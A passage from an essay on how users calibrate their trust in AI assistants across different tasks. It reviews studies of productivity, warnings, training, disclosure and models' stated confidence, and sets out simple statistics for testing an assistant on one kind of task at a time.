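Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these later figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably kept others away. People who refuse to work without AI may be right about its value, but they avoid the unassisted work that would let them check.

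Since then, people have reported large gains. In a survey METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median estimate among 349 technical workers was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much it had increased the *value* of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that would have taken her ten, but if she would never have built it without AI, she has not saved nine hours.

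METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. But the sample was not random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the medians may not describe technical workers in general.

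People also overestimate how much time a chatbot saves them on short, simple tasks. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 American participants, using tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. One group predicted that a chatbot would save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. Among people who did the tasks, those with the chatbot were only 7.5 seconds faster, a difference that could be due to chance. On the easier versions, they were 10 seconds slower. Writing the prompt alone took an average of 48.7 seconds across all tasks.

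The third study tested whether using the chatbot would correct this belief. Some people had to do two tasks with the chatbot, and others had to do two without it. Everyone then did two different, easy tasks and could choose whether to use it. The first group used it on 44.5% of these tasks and the second on 27.7%. People who had just used the chatbot were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Those who had first worked alone were no less likely to use the chatbot than another group that had started with a personality questionnaire, which suggests that using the chatbot had increased its later use.

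This is a kind of carry-over, since the later tasks were new, but it concerns speed and habit more than accuracy. Yu and colleagues measured the effect within a single session, so it may not last. They also acknowledge that people may simply have continued as they had begun.

### What regular users do learn

Other evidence suggests that people can learn which tasks an assistant does well. In Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-problem experiment, where participants saw a result after every choice, more than half ended up dividing the problems between people and the AI in the best way. The developers who held back tasks from METR's second trial evidently expected AI to help more with some tasks than with others. One avoided submitting work that he thought would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. Others had begun choosing different kinds of work to suit AI's strengths. Their expectations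 may well have been right, but nobody timed the tasks they withheld.

It is harder to tell whether long experience makes people more accurate. In METR's survey, people who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains. They may have become more skilled, but people who gain little may also stop using the tools, and regular users may overestimate their gains as much as anyone else. In the 2025 trial, developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours of use.

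Even so, those developers rejected more than half of the code the AI generated, so they were evaluating its individual answers but misjudged how long the work took overall.

Experience can help users without making their trust more accurate, because they learn to change the task. The designer may find that the assistant answers tenancy questions better when she pastes in the clause from her lease. Gans's model suggests that people should learn fastest in narrow, repetitive work, where tasks differ in only a few ways. After a year the designer will probably know fairly well which bugs the assistant can fix, because she has brought it hundreds of them and run every fix. In the same year she may have asked it three questions about her tenancy and never learned how any of them turned out.

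## What limits misplaced carry-over between tasks

A general warning won't make up for the designer's lack of evidence about the assistant's tenancy advice. ChatGPT, for example, displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Suppose she expects 90 right answers in 100 on both tasks, but the true rates are 90 for code and 60 for tenancy. If the notice makes her lower both estimates by 15 points, her tenancy estimate gets 15 points closer to the truth and her code estimate 15 points further from it, so her average error doesn't change. She will probably ring the advice line about her letter, as she should, but she may also start fixing bugs by hand that the assistant would have fixed.

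To improve how a user relies on the assistant for each task, a remedy has to change her trust by different amounts on different tasks. A study that reports only average trust across tasks can't show whether a remedy does this.

### General training

An overview of prompting did not help the consultants with the business case, possibly because advice on prompts helps people get more out of an assistant without showing them which tasks it does badly. A consultant who knew that GPT-4 could be wrong still had to work out that it was wrong about the brands.

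Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, argue from earlier research that people who don't understand a system judge it by superficial cues or by attitudes they already hold. They propose teaching pupils how machine learning works, with well-calibrated trust as an explicit goal. In one sample lesson, pupils sort animal cards by hand, draw the sorting rules as a tree and then program them. Haritz and colleagues have not tested whether the lessons improve trust.

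Such teaching might correct someone's overall view of AI, but it seems less likely to correct their view of how its reliability differs between tasks. Someone can know how a model learns without knowing whether it has learned a particular country's tenancy law. Even machine-learning experts wrongly expected AI to speed up the programmers in METR's first trial.

### Teaching people where a model fails

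More specific training teaches people which subjects a particular model tends to fail on. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that such lessons did not make people more accurate when they answered questions with GPT-3.5's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, think accuracy was partly the wrong measure. A person may learn that the model is weak on a subject and still use its answer because she has no better one.

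One study measured how well people could predict an AI model's failures. Twenty people, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, said whether they would use the model for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then read descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of them predicted its failures better the second time. The study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without reading the descriptions, so some of the gain may have come from reconsidering the questions.

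The lesson raised people's accuracy at predicting failures on ten subjects but lowered it on four. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on one set of factual questions and fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Stringham and colleagues think people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't clearly fit, which would mean that a warning about one kind of task can spread to another.

Better models may also have fewer weaknesses that users can be taught to expect. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A user who learned about GPT-4o's one weak skill would still be unprepared for most of its mistakes.

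### Showing people a model's limits

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested whether showing people an AI's limits improves their trust in it. The AI was an image classifier for skin cancer, not a chatbot. Each of 418 people in Britain rated 15 of its predictions, each shown with a score for its likely reliability. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, a second saw confident predictions, a third saw unconfident ones, and a fourth saw one of each. A fifth group also saw one of each and learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

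Only this demonstration of limits reliably affected how well people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the effect was small and inconsistent. It did not reliably change scores on a questionnaire about trust in the AI as a whole. The five kinds of introduction explained only about 3% of the variation in how well ratings of individual predictions matched performance.

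The set of 15 predictions a person saw explained about 30% of the variation in calibration, and Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than prior information. But part of that 30% comes from how they measured calibration. The AI was right more often in some sets than in others, so if two people saw different sets and gave identical ratings, one could be well calibrated and the other badly calibrated.

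Participants' calibration did not improve over the 15 predictions, which is unsurprising because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. The experiment covered a single task, so it shows how weak disclosure can be but not whether disclosure reduces carry-over. Ventura and colleagues also cite studies in which observed accuracy affected people more than stated accuracy. If that holds here, a notice about the assistant's accuracy on tenancy law may have little effect on someone who has watched a hundred of its scripts run successfully.

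### Making the assistant less humanlike

In Dreyfuss and Raux's 60-problem experiment, 15% of participants over-adopted the AI when it was presented as a "black box", compared with 34% when it was presented as humanlike, typing out its answers as a chatbot does. By the end, people who expected the black box to do well on easy problems were no more likely than others to expect it to do well on hard ones, whereas the two expectations remained linked for the humanlike version. This is the most direct evidence that changing how an AI is presented can weaken carry-over.

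The black box also lowered people's expectations overall, and they gave it fewer problems. After adjusting for their starting expectations, the difference in over-adoption was about 20 percentage points. However, the success rates made over-adoption more likely, so almost anything that made people warier would have helped. The experiment would have to be repeated with an AI that was better than people at both kinds of problem to show how much useful help people might lose with a plainer presentation.

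It is also hard to make a chatbot seem like a black box during a conversation. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that developers pay attention to empathetic replies and social pleasantries, which can lead users to think a model is more competent. Telling people what a language model is may have less effect. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested such messages and reports only "nuanced effects" on reliance.

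### Testing one kind of task at a time

The designer can also collect separate evidence for each kind of task. She should define each task narrowly, for example as deposit disputes in her own country rather than "legal questions", so that one success rate can reasonably describe it. She then gathers questions whose answers she can establish without the assistant. They should come from her ordinary work, because unusually easy or tricky ones would give the wrong rate. She asks the assistant each question in a new conversation, in her usual words, and marks only whether the answer is right.

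If the assistant's error rate is *e* and its answers are independent, the chance of *n* right answers in a row is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 14%, the chance of 20 in a row is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. Twenty right answers in a row therefore rule out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. An assistant that is wrong one time in ten would still answer 20 questions correctly 12% of the time. Ruling out error rates above 5% takes 59 right answers in a row, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05.

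| Error rate to rule out | Answers needed if all are right | Answers needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Above 15% | 19 | 30 |
| Above 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |

Dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick estimate when none is wrong. For 20 answers it gives 15%.

The right row depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the earlier example, the designer should skip the call about her letter only if the assistant is right more than 85% of the time, so she needs 19 right answers in a row. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would pass this test only 38% of the time, so she would usually reject an assistant that deserved her trust.

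She may not need that much certainty. In the Beta–Binomial model, if she first expects 60 in 100 answers to be right, seven right answers in a row raise her expectation to 86 in 100. That is enough to justify sending a letter unchecked if her starting estimate was sensible. The stricter standard suits someone who doubts her own starting estimate, or a company whose decision will cover thousands of answers.

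Testing also costs the designer £210 if she has to ring the advice line to mark each of seven tenancy answers. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, skipping the call saves her an average of £20 a letter, so she would have to send 11 letters to recover the £210. With only three tenancy questions a year, she should ring each time and keep a tally. Keeping a tally for scripts costs nothing extra, because she runs them anyway.

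Nobody could test every use of a general-purpose assistant this way. Asking 59 questions in each of the 60 categories in OpenAI's study of organisations would take 3,540 answers, and an update to the assistant could make the results out of date. Testing makes sense for tasks that come up often and take a lot of work to check every time.

### When nobody can score the answer

The designer will never see how some answers turn out, but she can often check parts of them. Her letter may depend on a deadline and a rule about deposits, and she can look up both in official guidance. She could also test the assistant on old disputes whose results a tribunal has published, though its training data may include the best-known ones. Or she could ask an adviser to mark a few of its answers mixed with some written by people, without saying which are which.

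If none of this is possible, she should start from how well assistants usually do on that kind of task and adjust only slightly for how this one did on other tasks. In the earlier calculation, one working script justified a rise of only 2 to 7 points for tenancy. She can also lower the stakes, for instance by deciding what to claim herself and using the assistant only for the wording.

Ventura and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. On matters of taste, where there is no right answer, the designer could write down her own choices for ten past decisions and see how much the assistant's choices differ.

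### Stated confidence in different domains

Users would need fewer tests if an assistant gave an accurate probability with each answer, but the probabilities would have to be equally accurate in every domain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the answers an assistant marks as 90% certain are right 95% of the time on code and 65% on tenancy. If the designer asks five coding questions for every tenancy question, those answers are right 90% of the time overall. She would learn to rely on the figure from her experience with scripts, and would then rely on it too much for tenancy.

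*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that calibration may transfer poorly to specialised domains, and that users may trust precise numbers too much even when they are accurate on average.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that models' stated confidence is more accurate in some domains than in others. They gave six sets of questions to 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models were 88% confident but right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test and underconfident on science and reading questions, which were easier for them.

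Part of this difference comes from difficulty alone. Michael and colleagues had the models guess the age at which a person would die and state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. On this set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 4 points for models trained to reason at length and 15 for the others.

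The calibration of newer models varies too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions of four types. Five models scored worse than random guessing with a constant confidence of 25%. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best scorers, was underconfident on all four types. On chemistry questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026), its average confidence matched its accuracy, at 83.8%. A user who had learned to read its confidence on the chemistry questions would therefore have doubted it too much on the *ConfidenceBench* questions, though the two tests also asked for confidence in different ways.

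A model's confidence can still be useful if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) tested 33 models on 1,500 questions and measured the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A chance of 50% would mean that confidence was useless. The average was 75% on applied and professional subjects and about 66% on science and formal reasoning. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), confidence was also least informative on science and technology for all four models tested.

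Cacioli's averages are more reliable than his results for any single model. When he split a model's questions into two halves, the strengths and weaknesses in one half barely predicted those in the other (a typical correlation of 0.16). A user therefore can't look up the subjects where her assistant's confidence is most informative.

Even in mathematics, one of the models' strongest subjects, stated confidence can be far too high. For *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. After they removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of solving each one, but it solved nine (10.3%).

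Its estimates did help to rank the problems. It solved 23.5% of those it had rated at 75% or more and 7.1% of the rest. The method probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because problems chosen for their high estimates will include many whose estimates are too high. The ranking is also uncertain, since it rests on nine solutions, some of which used the same argument.

The studies that compare domains do not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the newest models may do better. Until someone tests these models, a user should check an assistant's percentages separately on each kind of task before relying on them.

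### What developers can change

Developers may be able to make stated confidence more accurate without making models more capable. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models have fairly accurate internal signals of whether an answer is right, but that their stated confidence is almost unrelated to these signals. Adjusting the models' internal activity so that the two matched reduced the error in stated confidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* describes a training method that treats calibration as a separate goal, and reports that a small model trained this way was about as well calibrated on chemistry as leading commercial models. A developer using either method would still have to measure calibration in each domain, since a good average can hide poor calibration in some domains.

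An assistant could also decline to answer where it is weak. Suppose it gets 60 of 100 tenancy questions right, and a new rule makes it refuse 30 of the 40 it would get wrong and 20 of the 60 it would get right. It then gets 80% of the remaining 50 right, but users lose 20 correct answers. The designer should still ring the advice line, because 80% is below her break-even point of 85%. If she rang only when the assistant refused and otherwise sent its letter, she would lose an average of £35 per letter, compared with £30 if she always rang and £80 if she never did.

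Refusals are useful evidence only if the assistant refuses for the right reason. In *ConfidenceBench*, most refusals to answer questions about the wording of well-known books were due to copyright, not ignorance. Dewey, the parenting chatbot, already declines to answer when no stored question is a close enough match. It still gave some parents baffling answers, because its software measures similarity differently from how people judge it.

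Developers could also try to make an assistant fail where people expect it to, for example by using the human generalization function as a training target. Users could then more easily avoid the tasks it does badly. Ideally, developers would do this by removing the surprising mistakes, since making a model worse at hard tasks to match expectations would lose useful ability.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also encourages developers to tell users about changes to a model so that they know when to adjust their expectations. These notices would have to cover each kind of task separately, since a new version can be better overall but worse at coding, as GPT-6.2 Sol was.
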